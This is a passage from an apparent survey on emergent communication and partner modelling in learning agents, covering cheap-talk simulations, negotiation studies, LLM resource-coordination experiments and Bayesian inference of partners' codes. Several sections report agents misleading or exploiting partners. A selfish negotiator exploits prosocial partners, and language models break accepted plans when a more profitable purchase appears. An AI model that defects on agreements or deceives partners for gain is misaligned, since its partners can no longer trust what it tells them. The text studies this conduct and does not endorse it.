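When speaker and listener have the same interests, communication arises even from babbling. If the speaker happens to use one message slightly more often in a particular state, the listener, who knows this, moves its response to that message slightly towards that state. The message then yields a higher payoff in that state and a lower one in distant states, so the speaker uses it more in the first and less in the others, and the difference grows. Calvano and colleagues prove that any code the speaker settles on must achieve at least a certain share of the possible gain. This minimum is 98 per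 cent with the 21 states of their baseline, and it rises towards 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

The worst code that can last with 21 states has separate messages for the middle state and each of its two neighbours, then messages that cover groups of two, three and four states towards each end. In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, the final codes reached between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent.

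No run reached 100 per cent, even when the speaker started with a perfect code. Because the speaker sometimes sends messages at random, the listener never fully trusts an extreme message and responds more cautiously than the speaker would like. The speaker learns to exaggerate in response, and comes to use the same messages for different states near the ends of the scale. But when experimentation faded very slowly, the speaker nearly always found the perfect code.

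Calvano and colleagues prove that the speaker cannot settle on any equilibrium once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states). In the waiter example, the three-message equilibrium leaves other possible messages unused. This does no harm in Sobel and Crawford's theory, because the asker can read an unused message as if it were one of the three. But a waiter that experiments occasionally sends the unused messages at every price, so an asker who knows this responds to them by bringing 50 euros, the average price. When dinner costs 45 euros, the waiter wants the asker to bring 50, but the regular message for that price brings only 30. The waiter therefore learns to send an unused message instead, and the equilibrium breaks down.

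In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the code kept changing in a cycle. The highest states permanently shared one or more messages. In each state below them, the speaker learned to send a higher state's message, which left the lowest state's old message almost unused. The listener then took that message to mean nothing in particular and responded with an average action, so the speaker began using it for states near the middle, and the cycle continued. At any moment the code was close to perfect, and the listener always interpreted messages by the current version. Both agents did better than in the best equilibrium of the original game. As with the waiter, the speaker gains along with the listener because its average loss is the listener's plus *b*².

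The bound on the number of messages applies only in equilibrium, although Garrido-Merchán calls it "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed". Condorelli and Furlan's agents stayed within it, but agents that keep changing their codes are never in equilibrium and can exceed it. At a bias of 0.1 the bound is two messages, but the speaker in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues used many more and kept changing the messages' meanings.

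The two simulation studies probably reached different results because their listeners and their experimentation differed. Condorelli and Furlan's listener had to learn the code by trial, and the speaker gradually stopped experimenting, so old habits could become fixed. The cycles in Calvano and colleagues' study depend on a listener that keeps up with the speaker. They prove that their results also hold for a listener that learns faster than the speaker, but they suspect that a slower one would get less information and that communication might collapse into babbling. They have not yet tested whether people could follow such a language.

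In their simulations, letting experimentation fade slowly led to a perfect code when interests agreed, but it lowered the speaker's reward when there was a bias. A designer who doesn't know whether the two sides want the same thing may therefore prefer a speaker that stops experimenting sooner, even if the code is then slightly imperfect.

### Negotiating with and without talk

In a negotiation both agents have private information and something to lose. Cao and colleagues ran an early negotiation experiment with neural networks that learned only from reward. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had hidden values for the three items. They took turns making proposals until one accepted the other's latest offer, and if they ran out of turns neither got anything. In some versions they could see each other's proposals, and in others they could send, without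 penalty, strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start.

Free symbols helped only the prosocial agents. Their joint reward was 0.95 of the maximum without messages and 0.99 with them. For selfish agents it was 0.77 without messages and 0.75 with them, a difference well within the variation between games. A classifier given the prosocial agents' messages identified the hidden values of the agent that moved second 81 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. With the selfish agents' messages it did little better than chance, since most of them repeated a single symbol. Selfish agents did learn to share fairly when they could see each other's proposals, which bound the agent that made them.

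Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 result rules out communication only when the bias is large, but Cao and colleagues cite it for the stronger claim that no communication is to be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount. Later work with self-interested learners has not supported their conclusion either. Condorelli and Furlan's agents learned to communicate despite a bias, as did the neural networks in a 2021 study they cite by Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues. The 2018 result of Cao and colleagues is best read as a failure of particular agents in a particular game. They suspected that one reason was that their agents could not remember earlier games and so could not punish a partner for misleading them.

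Language models already share a language. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) gave pairs of them a common supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent had private projects that needed particular mixtures; one project, for example, needed three wood and two stone and earned 50 points. Each agent could send up to five messages before both bought resources at the same time. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing. Each game had four rounds. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

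Yao and colleagues varied how compatible the agents' goals were. They measured compatibility as the highest joint reward the pair could earn, divided by the sum of what each agent could earn with all the resources to itself. The table compares pairs that could talk with pairs that had to buy without talking. Efficiency is the joint reward as a share of the best possible joint reward.

| Compatibility of goals | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Rounds within supply, without talk | Rounds within supply, with talk |
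|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talk raised efficiency by 45 points when the goals conflicted most and by 30 when they were fully compatible. The waiter's bias made talk less useful, but here both agents lose everything if they ask for too much, so even strong rivals share an interest in telling each other what they will buy. The agents also had no bias towards inflating a number. They had to agree on one of many workable plans.

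The pairs still fell short of what they could have earned. Every model could find the best division when it saw both sets of projects and worked alone, so Yao and colleagues blame a failure of grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. They describe four kinds of failure:

- Some models did worse when their partner's memory was wiped after every round. The share of rounds with the best joint result fell by 7.7 points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, but it rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to talk for longer.
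- Agents stuck to early plans. After a round that was workable but not the best possible, they repeated the same purchases 29 per cent of the time.
- They split resources equally without asking what the other needed. This happened in one round in eight, and nearly half of those rounds ended with a result below the best.
- They agreed on quantities and then bought something else. A language model that graded the transcripts found a broken agreement in 41.7 per cent of the rounds in which the pair asked for too much.

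To test whether missing information was the cause, Yao and colleagues showed both agents all the projects at the start, in 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent, and wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds. But the pairs reached the best result no more often (50.0 per cent, against 52.9), and they stuck to a poor plan about twice as often. Agreements broke about as often (13.8 per cent of rounds, against 14.8). In a trial of only 12 games, the agents also saw each other's reward functions and reached the best result 64.6 per cent of the time, which may mean that it helps to know a partner's preferences as well as its needs.

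When goals conflicted, pairs of different models often did better than two copies of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together reached 79.8 per cent efficiency, while same-model pairs reached 63.7 and 68.2 per cent. Agents with private codes would fail when paired with different agents, but these models all communicated in English. Yao and colleagues did not test flagship models or people, so the size of the gap may differ for stronger systems.

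### What refusals and misleading answers reveal

The asker can learn about the listener's concern from a refusal. If the asker knows that the walk would lower the local's payoff by 1 and raise the asker's by 4, a refusal means that the local's concern is at most ¼, and a "yes" means that it is more. If the favour lowered the local's payoff by only 0.1 and the asker still gained 4, the threshold would be 0.025, so refusing a small favour is much stronger evidence of low concern than refusing a large one.

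The asker rarely knows the listener's cost. Suppose half the locals have a concern of 0.5 and half have none, and each local is busy one day in five, when the walk costs them 3 instead of 1. The asker's gain is worth 2 to a caring local, who therefore agrees on ordinary days and refuses on busy ones. An uncaring local always refuses. After one refusal, the probability that the local cares is (½ × 0.2) / (½ × 0.2 + ½ × 1), or one in six.

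After one refusal, asking the same local again on another day succeeds with probability 1/6 × 0.8, about 13 per cent, and loses the asker 0.47 on average. If the two will not meet again after that, the asker should not make the second request. But a "yes" would show that the local cares, and every later request to that local would bring 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2 on average. The second request is therefore worthwhile if at least two more meetings will follow it. An asker that stops after the first refusal never finds out which locals care but were busy that day.

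Misleading answers are harder to interpret because different motives can produce the same answer. Suppose the restaurant that serves hot food changes at random every evening, and someone who likes hot food asks three locals which restaurant is better.

| Local | When the hot food is on the left | When it is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Likes hot food | "Left" | "Right" |
| Likes cold food | "Right" | "Left" |
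| Works for the left restaurant | "Left" | "Left" |

If the asker hears "left" and gets a cold dinner, the local probably doesn't share its taste. With the three kinds of local equally common and one answer in ten wrong, the probability of a shared taste falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 19. The other two kinds, a local with the opposite taste and one who works for the left restaurant and recommends it wherever the hot food is, remain equally likely until an evening when the hot food is on the left. The asker needs to tell them apart because it can reverse the advice of the first but can't use the advice of the second. Hearing "right" is evidence against the second kind even before dinner, since a local who works for the left restaurant would rarely say it.

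The asker can also detect the waiter's bias by comparing its answers with the bill. When the waiter expects the asker to take its figures at face value, it names the price plus 5 euros, so the gap equals the bias. When it expects the asker to subtract 5, it adds 10, so the gap is the bias plus the expected discount. In the three-message equilibrium no answer is false, and the bias shows only in how vague the answers are. Each interval is 20 euros wider than the one below, which is four times the bias. An asker would need a long record of answers and bills to notice this.

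Learning agents can pick up such differences without being told what to look for. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent to negotiate with ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial. The agent was given a label identifying each partner and learned a list of numbers for each one. When the researchers plotted these lists, the selfish and prosocial partners formed separate groups, although the agent had seen only how they negotiated.

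A selfish agent used this knowledge to exploit the generous partners. When it moved first, could exchange only proposals, and had one prosocial partner among the ten, the labels raised its reward with that partner from 0.81 to 0.96 of the maximum. But the agent had played many games with every partner, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly it could judge a new one.

Broken agreements are ambiguous too. Yao and colleagues read the models' private notes and found two recurring patterns. Sometimes a model worked out its purchases afresh, without referring to the plan it had itself proposed. Other times, a model dropped an accepted plan once it noticed a purchase that would earn it more. The partner sees only the purchases, so after one round it cannot tell a poor memory from a selfish preference. Over many rounds, a forgetful agent should sometimes break agreements to its own disadvantage,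 which a selfish agent would avoid. Yao and colleagues leave it to future work to separate failures of understanding from deliberate defection.

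## Telling a different code from a different preference

Even an honest and willing local can send the asker to a cold dinner, because of a different code, a missing concept, a different preference or a mistake. The asker sees only the reply, so it has to tell these explanations apart by what each predicts about later replies and actions.

### Four reasons for an unexpected reply

Suppose the signs on the two restaurants read "Anchor" and "Bell", and the hot food moves between them at random from evening to evening.

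A different code affects every use of the words, but not where the local eats. A local who has the two names the wrong way round says "the Bell" when it means the Anchor, whatever the question, and goes to the Bell when somebody says "Meet me at the Anchor". A missing concept makes the replies uninformative. If a local never notices whether food is hot or cold, neither its answers nor its choice of where to eat depends on where the hot food is. A different preference changes what the local recommends and where it eats, but not its answers about facts. A plain error can affect any reply, and probably won't recur when the asker repeats the question.

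The table shows how often each kind of local would name, or eat at, the restaurant with the hot food.

| Local | "Which one is better?" | "Which one serves hot food?" | Where the local eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes hot food, swaps the names | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Likes cold food | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Doesn't notice hot or cold | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Likes hot food, misspeaks one time in ten | 90% | 90% | 100% |

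The rows differ, so an asker who could observe all three columns over enough evenings could work out which row describes the local. A single wrong name isn't enough, because it fits every row.

Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, make similar distinctions for human conversation. In their model, a partner's identity sets which messages the partner is likely to send and which words the partner normally uses for each. Fidelity is the probability that the partner uses those words rather than an unrelated form. Knowledge is the probability that the partner means what a well-informed speaker would mean. A British speaker who calls an engine cover a "bonnet" has a different code from an American and may use it with perfect fidelity. Taste has no parameter of its own and would have to be part of identity along with the code, although these are the two explanations that an asker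 most easily confuses.

People treat a speaker's habitual errors differently from slips. In a 2019 experiment by Caffarra and Martin, which Wu and Cai describe, Spanish listeners heard native and British speakers make two kinds of grammatical error. English speakers of Spanish often get a noun's gender wrong but seldom combine a plural article with a singular noun. When native speakers made these errors, both kinds set off a brain response that researchers associate with repairing a sentence. When British speakers made them, only the unusual error set off this response, and it came later.

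### Two locals who give the same replies

Now compare a local who likes hot food but swaps the names with a local who likes cold food and uses the names correctly. Each evening the asker asks "Which one is better?" If the hot food is at the Anchor, both say "the Bell". If it is at the Bell, both say "the Anchor". By Bayes' rule,

P(code | replies) / P(taste | replies) = [P(replies | code) / P(replies | taste)] × [P(code) / P(taste)],

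where "code" stands for the local with the swapped names and "taste" for the one who likes cold food. The two are equally likely to produce any series of replies, so the ratio in the first bracket is always 1. The odds after a thousand evenings are therefore the odds the asker started with. An asker that gave each explanation a probability of one half stays at one half. Slips of the tongue don't help if both locals make them equally often.

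The asker may well be confident, but its confidence comes from its prior beliefs about the locals. If 1 local in 100 swaps the names and 4 in 10 like cold food, the taste explanation is 98.5 per cent likely from the start, and the replies don't change that. The two differences can also cancel out. A local who likes cold food and swaps the names always sends the asker to the hot food, so even perfect advice doesn't prove that the asker and the local share a code and a taste.

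The asker can learn whether the local swaps the names or has different tastes by watching where it eats. Suppose locals eat at the place they prefer nine evenings in ten, and the asker sees this local at the Anchor on an evening when the Anchor has the hot food. The probability that the local swaps the names rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and a second such evening raises it to 99. The asker could also point at a building and ask its name, since taste doesn't affect the answer.

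What someone eats for dinner is evidence of their taste only if people mostly eat what they like. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observed behaviour can establish this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner *p*, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. For any planner *p* they define an opposite planner −*p*, which does with a reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Applying −*p* to −R therefore gives the same behaviour as applying *p* to R. A local who seeks out the food it likes behaves exactly like a local with the opposite tastes who reliably picks the worse dinner. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the reversed description is about as short as the original. The observer has to assume something about how people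 choose. For the asker this assumption is mild, since few people eat what they dislike every night.

False beliefs are a more common complication. The local at the Bell may wrongly think that the hot food is there tonight. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and planning biases together. A few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences. People who judged the same actions also found them ambiguous and offered several explanations, and the program reproduced that range of explanations.

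### When the difference matters

If the asker only ever wants dinner advice from this one local, it can go to whichever restaurant the local does not name. This works equally well with both kinds of local, so the asker gains nothing by finding out which kind it has met.

Economists make the same distinction. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and a researcher can make some predictions without choosing among them if the records cover enough variation in conditions. Denmark had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records contained little evidence of how buyers would respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues therefore had to estimate buyers' preferences before they could predict the response.

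The asker has the same difficulty in a new task. If it asks the local which restaurant opens on Sundays, the name-swapper gives the wrong name and the cold-food lover gives the right one. An asker that has learned to reverse everything the local says will go wrong with the cold-food lover, and one that reverses only recommendations will go wrong with the name-swapper. If the two kinds of local are equally likely, neither asker does better than chance.

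The asker takes a greater risk when it makes a choice on the listener's behalf. Suppose it wants to thank the local by bringing it dinner. The name-swapper would like a hot dinner and the other local a cold one, so an asker that settles on the wrong explanation will bring the wrong dinner every time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes the more general danger that an observer who doesn't know how a person's behaviour departs from optimal behaviour may infer a reward that favours the worst possible behaviour.

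The explanation also affects what the asker should expect from other people. If the two restaurants exchanged buildings last year, older residents may still use the old names, so one local's swapped names are good evidence of how its neighbours use them. A local's taste for cold food may be only weak evidence of its neighbours' tastes. To use such evidence, the asker has to keep track of which habits and tastes are shared across the town rather than particular to one local.

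### Working out a partner's code

Inference about a single partner's code is another application of Bayes' rule:

P(φ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) × P(φ).

Here φ (phi) is a possible code and D is everything the asker has observed of the partner. Suppose 1 local in 100 swaps the names of the Anchor and the Bell, and every local misspeaks one time in ten. The asker points at the Anchor, asks what it is called, and hears "the Bell". The probability that the local swaps the names rises only from 1 to 8 per cent, because slips are much more common than swapped names. If the local gives the same answer a second time, the probability rises to 45 per cent, and after a third it is 88 per cent. Repeating the question therefore helps distinguish a code from an error, if the slips are independent.

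The same reasoning can establish a code between agents who start without one. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, simulate two agents with two words and two objects. This is equivalent to the game with the red and blue cards, where each card can stand for either direction. There are four possible codes, all equally likely at the start. Suppose the hot food is on the left, the local shows red, and the asker happens to go left.

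The local now drops the two codes in which red means right, because an asker who used them would have gone right. The asker compares the red card with the blue one the local could have shown. A local for whom red meant left and blue meant right would have shown red, while one for whom both cards meant the same would have been equally likely to show either. The asker's probabilities become ½ for the code in which red means left and blue means right, ¼ for each code in which the cards mean the same, and 0 for the reverse code. Blue now probably means right, although the local has not shown it yet. If both agents take their best option, they never fail again, whereas the urn learners had barely improved on guessing after the same lucky evening.

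A failure is harder to learn from. If the asker sees red and goes right, it learns that the local meant left, while the local learns that the asker took red to mean right. Each adjusts to the other, and their beliefs conflict. Hawkins and colleagues therefore give older evidence less weight. At their setting, an event ten rounds back counts about a tenth as much as the latest one, so an early misunderstanding matters less over time.

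### One partner and the whole community

A speaker with many partners could keep a single set of beliefs about what words mean and update it after every conversation. It would then carry one partner's quirks over to the next. It could keep separate beliefs for each partner, but then it would start from nothing with every stranger. The model of Hawkins and colleagues, which they call CHAI, has two levels and avoids both problems:

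P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ).

Here φₖ is partner *k*'s code, and Dₖ is the evidence from conversations with that partner. Θ (theta) describes which meanings are typical in the community and how much people differ. The first factor measures how well a code explains what partner *k* has done, the second how common such a code would be in the community, and the third how plausible Θ was beforehand. The speaker updates its beliefs about the community by averaging over the codes its partners may have, and it starts from those beliefs when it meets the next stranger.

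How much a speaker's learning about one partner carries over to others depends on how much people vary. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) uses a number for how strongly a word applies to an object. The community's number varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each partner's varies around the community's with the same standard deviation. Suppose a speaker has learned exactly that its first partner's number is *v*. Its best guess for a stranger's number is then *v*/2, because the community and the partner's own habits are equally good explanations for *v*. After *n* partners who all have the number *v*, the guess is *n*/(*n* + 1) × *v*, so three partners give ¾*v*. A speaker with a single set of beliefs for everyone would guess *v* after the first partner, and one that kept its partners entirely separate would always guess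 0.

In the simulations, a listener met a new speaker every four rounds, and each speaker used the same word for the same object. The listener started at 50 per cent accuracy with the first speaker, fell back nearly to that level with the second, and started at about 75 per cent with the fourth.

These models all describe games in which speaker and listener want the same thing, so they attribute every odd choice to a different code or a mistake. In the restaurant example, such a model would wrongly interpret a liking for cold food as a swapped name, and would then assign a higher probability to swapped names among the neighbours. It would need a second hidden variable for taste, at both levels. For realistic vocabularies, researchers approximate the calculation with neural networks that learn from many partners.

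### What people do with their partners

People's messages get shorter as they keep talking with the same partner, the short versions are specific to that partner, and they spread to the community only gradually. These three findings motivated the two-level model. The evidence comes from repeated referential games, usually with tangrams, which are abstract figures that are hard to name. In a 1964 study of such games, a speaker might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and end with "martini".

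Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, analysed typed messages from 83 pairs who referred to each of twelve tangrams six times. In the first round, 75 per cent of listeners sent at least one message, often a question, and in the last round 4 per cent did. Speakers shortened their descriptions by dropping whole phrases at a time, and were more likely to do so after the listener had chosen correctly than after a mistake. Each pair settled on stable labels, but the labels differed between pairs.

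According to CHAI, speakers open with long messages to reduce the risk of misleading the listener. In one simulation, each of two words has a 55 per cent chance of meaning the target in the listener's code. One word alone misleads the listener 45 per cent of the time. Two words mislead it only if both are wrong, which happens 20 per cent of the time. In about half the cases the words contradict each other, and the listener learns nothing. The speaker loses far more by misleading the listener than by leaving it uncertain, so the second word is worth the effort. After several successes one word is safe enough, and the average message shrinks from about 1.5 words to 1.

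The main evidence for the second finding is a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark. After six rounds, they replaced the listener with a new one. The speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again. Listeners misunderstood only about 2 per cent of the time throughout.

To study how labels spread through a community, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three members, using the same four tangrams throughout. Descriptions got shorter with each partner and longer again when the partner changed, but each new partner got a shorter opening description than the one before. Over the three games, group members who were not currently playing together also became more likely to use the same words. Speakers can't have been using a single set of beliefs for all partners, because descriptions lengthened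 with each change, or entirely separate beliefs for each partner, because the opening descriptions got shorter. An earlier drawing game by Fay and colleagues had shown a similar pattern, but with only four groups of eight.

In a further experiment, 127 pairs developed meanings for invented words such as "niwa". Some pairs regularly had to distinguish objects as similar as two shades of blue square, and others never did. Afterwards, members of the pairs that never needed such fine distinctions reported an average of 2.3 words that covered two objects, compared with 0.04 in the pairs that always needed them. The most common vocabulary among people who never needed the distinctions had no separate words for the shades, although many of them reported a mixture of general and specific words. Nothing suggests that people without the specific words couldn't see the difference, but an asker could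 easily mistake their missing words for a missing concept.

### Learning one speaker's habits

Wu and Cai's review describes three ways people form a model of a particular partner. They can start from a category, based on cues such as a child's voice or a foreign accent. They can also observe how the partner uses words and keep track of whether the partner has been right.

Listeners can learn how a particular speaker uses words by observing that speaker. In a 2016 study, listeners heard one speaker who favoured "some" and another who favoured "many", and came to expect the two to use these words differently. In another study, people learned how probable an event had to be before a particular speaker said it "might" happen. This learning extends to words they have not heard the speaker use. In an experiment by Pogue and colleagues, one speaker said "the big cake" when there were two cakes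 and another said just "the cake". Readers later attributed precise instructions containing new adjectives to the first speaker. They did not generalize in the same way from a speaker who gave more detail than necessary, perhaps because most people sometimes do that.

At three, children notice which of two speakers has been wrong, and from about four they use that record to decide whom to believe. They also consider where an error comes from. Rett and White (2022) played five- and six-year-olds recordings of two women, one of whom made mistakes such as "that am a ball". When both women had native accents, most children accepted the grammatical speaker's meaning for a new word. When both had foreign accents, the children chose between them at chance, although they were just as good at saying which woman had "said silly things". They gave the foreign-accented speaker's mistakes less weight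 as evidence against her.

### Could priming or memory explain it?

None of this shows directly that people reason about a partner's code. People more easily produce words they have just heard or said, an effect called priming, and conversation partners might converge for that reason alone. Hawkins and colleagues accept that priming plays a part but doubt that it is enough. Priming predicts that partners will settle on the same description, but not that the description will be short. Speakers also shorten their messages when the listener isn't allowed to speak and the only feedback is whether the choice was right, so the listener's words can't be priming them. If the listener keeps choosing wrongly, speakers keep their messages long.

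Simple reinforcement has a similar problem. A rule that makes a message more likely after it succeeds, as with the urns, would strengthen the long description. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to the rule rather than to learning from reward in general. An agent can learn from reward and still estimate its partner's code separately from deciding what to say.

Practice at describing tangrams doesn't seem to explain why messages get shorter. When Hupet and Chantraine (1992) asked people to describe the same figures repeatedly for an imaginary partner who would read the descriptions later, the descriptions didn't shorten, and some grew longer. Practice also doesn't explain why speakers return to longer messages with a new partner. It could still account for part of the improvement from one partner to the next, if people kept separate beliefs about each partner and also became more skilled.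 The best evidence against that combination is that different groups of four arrived at different labels, which general skill would not produce.

Memory is a stronger explanation when it includes the partner. Horton and Gerrig propose that seeing or hearing a partner brings back what people associate with that person, so people can adapt without special reasoning about what the partner knows. This explains why people associate labels with particular partners. It also fits an experiment by Metzing and Brennan (2003), in which a new name for a familiar object confused listeners more when the partner who had established the old name used it than when somebody else did. If listeners remembered only the name, the new one should have confused them equally in both cases.

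Some findings are harder to explain by memories of a partner, because people adapt before they have any. Participants copied a computer's words more often when its start-up screen presented it as basic rather than advanced, even though both systems behaved identically. In another study, bidialectal speakers chose "apartment" or "flat" according to the dialect of the partner who was listening, and did so as strongly when the partner's message was written and so carried no accent. Memories of similar systems or speakers might still produce these effects. Ahn and Brown-Schmidt (2020) tested the memory account directly by making speakers recall what they had to describe. This did not increase the partner's effect, but the task made it easy to remember who knew what, so the test was not decisive.

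*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares real pairs of language models with artificial pairs, whose members did the same task but never talked to each other. If both kinds of pair match equally well, the agreement comes from the task and not from the partner. If real pairs match better, practice at the task alone would not explain the difference, but either memory of the partner or a model of the partner could.

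To separate those two, one would have to look for effects that go beyond the remembered words. One example is the readers who expected a speaker to be as careful with new adjectives as with "big". Wu and Cai's model predicts another because it uses one fidelity for both directions of communication. People who learn as listeners that a partner's words are unreliable should then speak more explicitly to that partner. A memory of the partner's slips would give them no obvious reason to do so.

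## Speakers trained with many different listeners

So far the asker has known which kinds of local it might meet and how common each kind is. Designers can rarely specify this for real listeners, but they can train a speaker with many listeners so that it learns how they differ and how to tell them apart.

### Slow learning that produces fast learning

In most studies of this kind, researchers build a population of listeners and set some aside for testing. In each training episode, the speaker talks many times with one randomly chosen listener. The speaker has a memory, often a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from one exchange to the next. The hidden state resets after each episode. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over whole episodes. During testing the weights usually stay fixed, so the speaker can learn about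 a new listener only through its memory. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because slow learning over many episodes teaches the speaker to learn quickly within each one.

Suppose the asker trains in the town where half the locals like hot food and half like cold, and spends ten evenings with each local. Every evening it asks "Which one is better?" Without a memory, it averages five hot dinners out of ten, whatever it does with the answers. With a memory, it can follow the first recommendation, notice whether the dinner was hot, and then follow or reverse the other nine, which averages 9.5 hot dinners. The reward therefore favours an asker that remembers the first evening, even if nobody has told it that locals have different tastes.

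The same holds for any hidden difference between listeners. The speaker could start with each type's share of the training population and use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities from its history with the current listener, as it can for a partner's code. No speaker can earn a higher average return than one that computes these probabilities and plans with them, so training pushes the speaker towards using its memory in a way that leads to the same choices. Training can also teach the speaker to probe, because the return includes later exchanges, which benefit from what the speaker learns. Garrido-Merchán describes the partner's identity as a type and the training distribution as the prior, and says that recurrent networks trained this way carry an implicit posterior in their hidden state.

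The training population therefore limits what the speaker can infer. If everyone in the training town liked hot food, the asker would learn to follow every recommendation and would gain nothing from remembering its past dinners. When it first met someone who liked cold food, it would keep following their recommendations and get ten cold dinners in a row.

Some researchers train the inference explicitly. Designers usually know the type of every training partner or task, and *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) uses this knowledge to train a separate network that estimates the probability of each type. In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (2021), Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues trained a network to form approximate beliefs about other agents' strategies, together with a policy that uses those beliefs. They approximated the beliefs because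 calculating them exactly is intractable in most settings.

### Finding one code among 120

*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021) tested the purely implicit version on codes. The game has five landmarks and five messages. At each step, one landmark, chosen at random, holds a reward that only the speaker can see. The speaker sends a message, the listener picks a landmark, and both score 1 if it is the one with the reward. Each hand-coded partner has a different one of the 120 possible one-to-one codes, with 60 used for training and 60 for testing. Whether it is speaking or listening, an agent has to find out which message stands for which landmark.

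How fast a speaker can work out the listener's code depends on its feedback. If it sees which landmark the listener picks, each new message reveals one pairing, and four exchanges settle the whole code because the fifth message must stand for the remaining landmark. If it sees only success or failure, a wrong try rules out a single pairing. A speaker that could test any pairing it liked would need 2.8 tries on average for the first landmark, then 2.25, 1.67 and 1 for the next three. That is about 7.7 tries in total, and never more than 10. No strategy could average fewer than 6.9 tries, because picking out one code among 120 takes log₂ 120 = 6.9 bits and each success-or-failure result supplies at most one.

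In the actual game the target changes at random, so the speaker learns while it plays. Suppose it sees only success or failure, tries the messages for each landmark in a fixed order, and skips any it already knows to mean another landmark. For each pair of landmarks, there is a one-half chance that it tries one landmark's message for the other before learning what that message means. There are ten pairs, so it makes five mistakes on average and scores about 45 in a 50-step episode. A speaker that also saw the listener's choices would make 4/5 + 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 ≈ 2.7 mistakes on average and score about 47.

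Charakorn and colleagues' agents received their own previous action and reward, and averaged 34.9 with the 60 unfamiliar partners. Their chance of success rose during the episode, so they were adapting to each partner, but they made about three times as many mistakes as the simple strategy above. Agents that did not receive the reward scored below 10, the score that random choices would earn.

Random choices do better than these agents, probably because of how the researchers divided the codes between training and test. Each pairing of a message with a landmark occurs in 24 of the 120 codes, so if it occurs in 14 training codes, it occurs in only 10 test codes. An agent that cannot tell its partners apart does best in training by using the pairings that are common there, and those pairings are rare in the test.

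Charakorn and colleagues also varied the number of training partners while keeping the amount of training the same. The fewer partners agents had trained with (60, 45, 30 or 15), the worse they did with unfamiliar ones. In another test, they listed all 120 codes in order and trained agents on the first half. The agents did as well as before in training, but their scores with new partners fell sharply. If the list was in numerical order, 48 of the 60 test codes began with a pairing that never occurred in training. In terms of Bayes' rule, the agents had learned a prior of zero for these pairings, which no evidence could raise.

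The trained agents performed steadily in episodes ten times as long as those in training. When the partner changed in the middle of an episode, they adapted again, but more slowly. Charakorn and colleagues suspect this is because the network uses its empty memory as a sign that the partner is new, and the memory wasn't empty after a switch.

They also tried partners that had learned their own codes. Agents trained in pairs by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 38.8 with their training partners but 10.4 with agents from other runs, which is no better than chance. The agent trained with many hand-coded speakers scored 25.6 as a listener to these unfamiliar speakers. This is lower than its score with hand-coded partners, but it had never been paired with a speaker that could learn.

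### Listeners who understand different things

A listener may know the speaker's words but be unable to use some of them. *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* (Corona, Alaniz and Akata, 2019) studies a speaker that describes one of two pictures by a single visual attribute, such as "black wing". Each simulated listener understands some attributes and not others, and it guesses when it doesn't understand the attribute well enough to see a difference between the pictures.

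The main population has 25 clusters of 100 listeners. The members of a cluster tend to understand the same attributes, so a listener who fails with one colour word may well fail with others. In testing, the speaker meets new listeners from the same 25 clusters.

After each game, a recurrent network takes in the attribute the speaker used and whether the listener was right. Its hidden state, which Corona and colleagues call the agent embedding, is the speaker's record of this listener. Another network uses the embedding and the two pictures to predict the reward for each attribute the speaker might mention. These predictions are a readable model of the listener because they show which attributes the speaker expects to work.

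Each game gives only weak evidence of what a listener understands. Suppose a listener that doesn't understand an attribute guesses and is right half the time, while one that does understand it always succeeds. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the listener understands is 67 per cent after one success, 89 after three and 97 after five, whereas a single failure shows that it doesn't. Each such result gives at most 0.32 bits of information. Identifying one of 25 clusters takes log₂ 25 = 4.6 bits, and therefore at least 14 games on average, even if all members of a cluster understood the same attributes.

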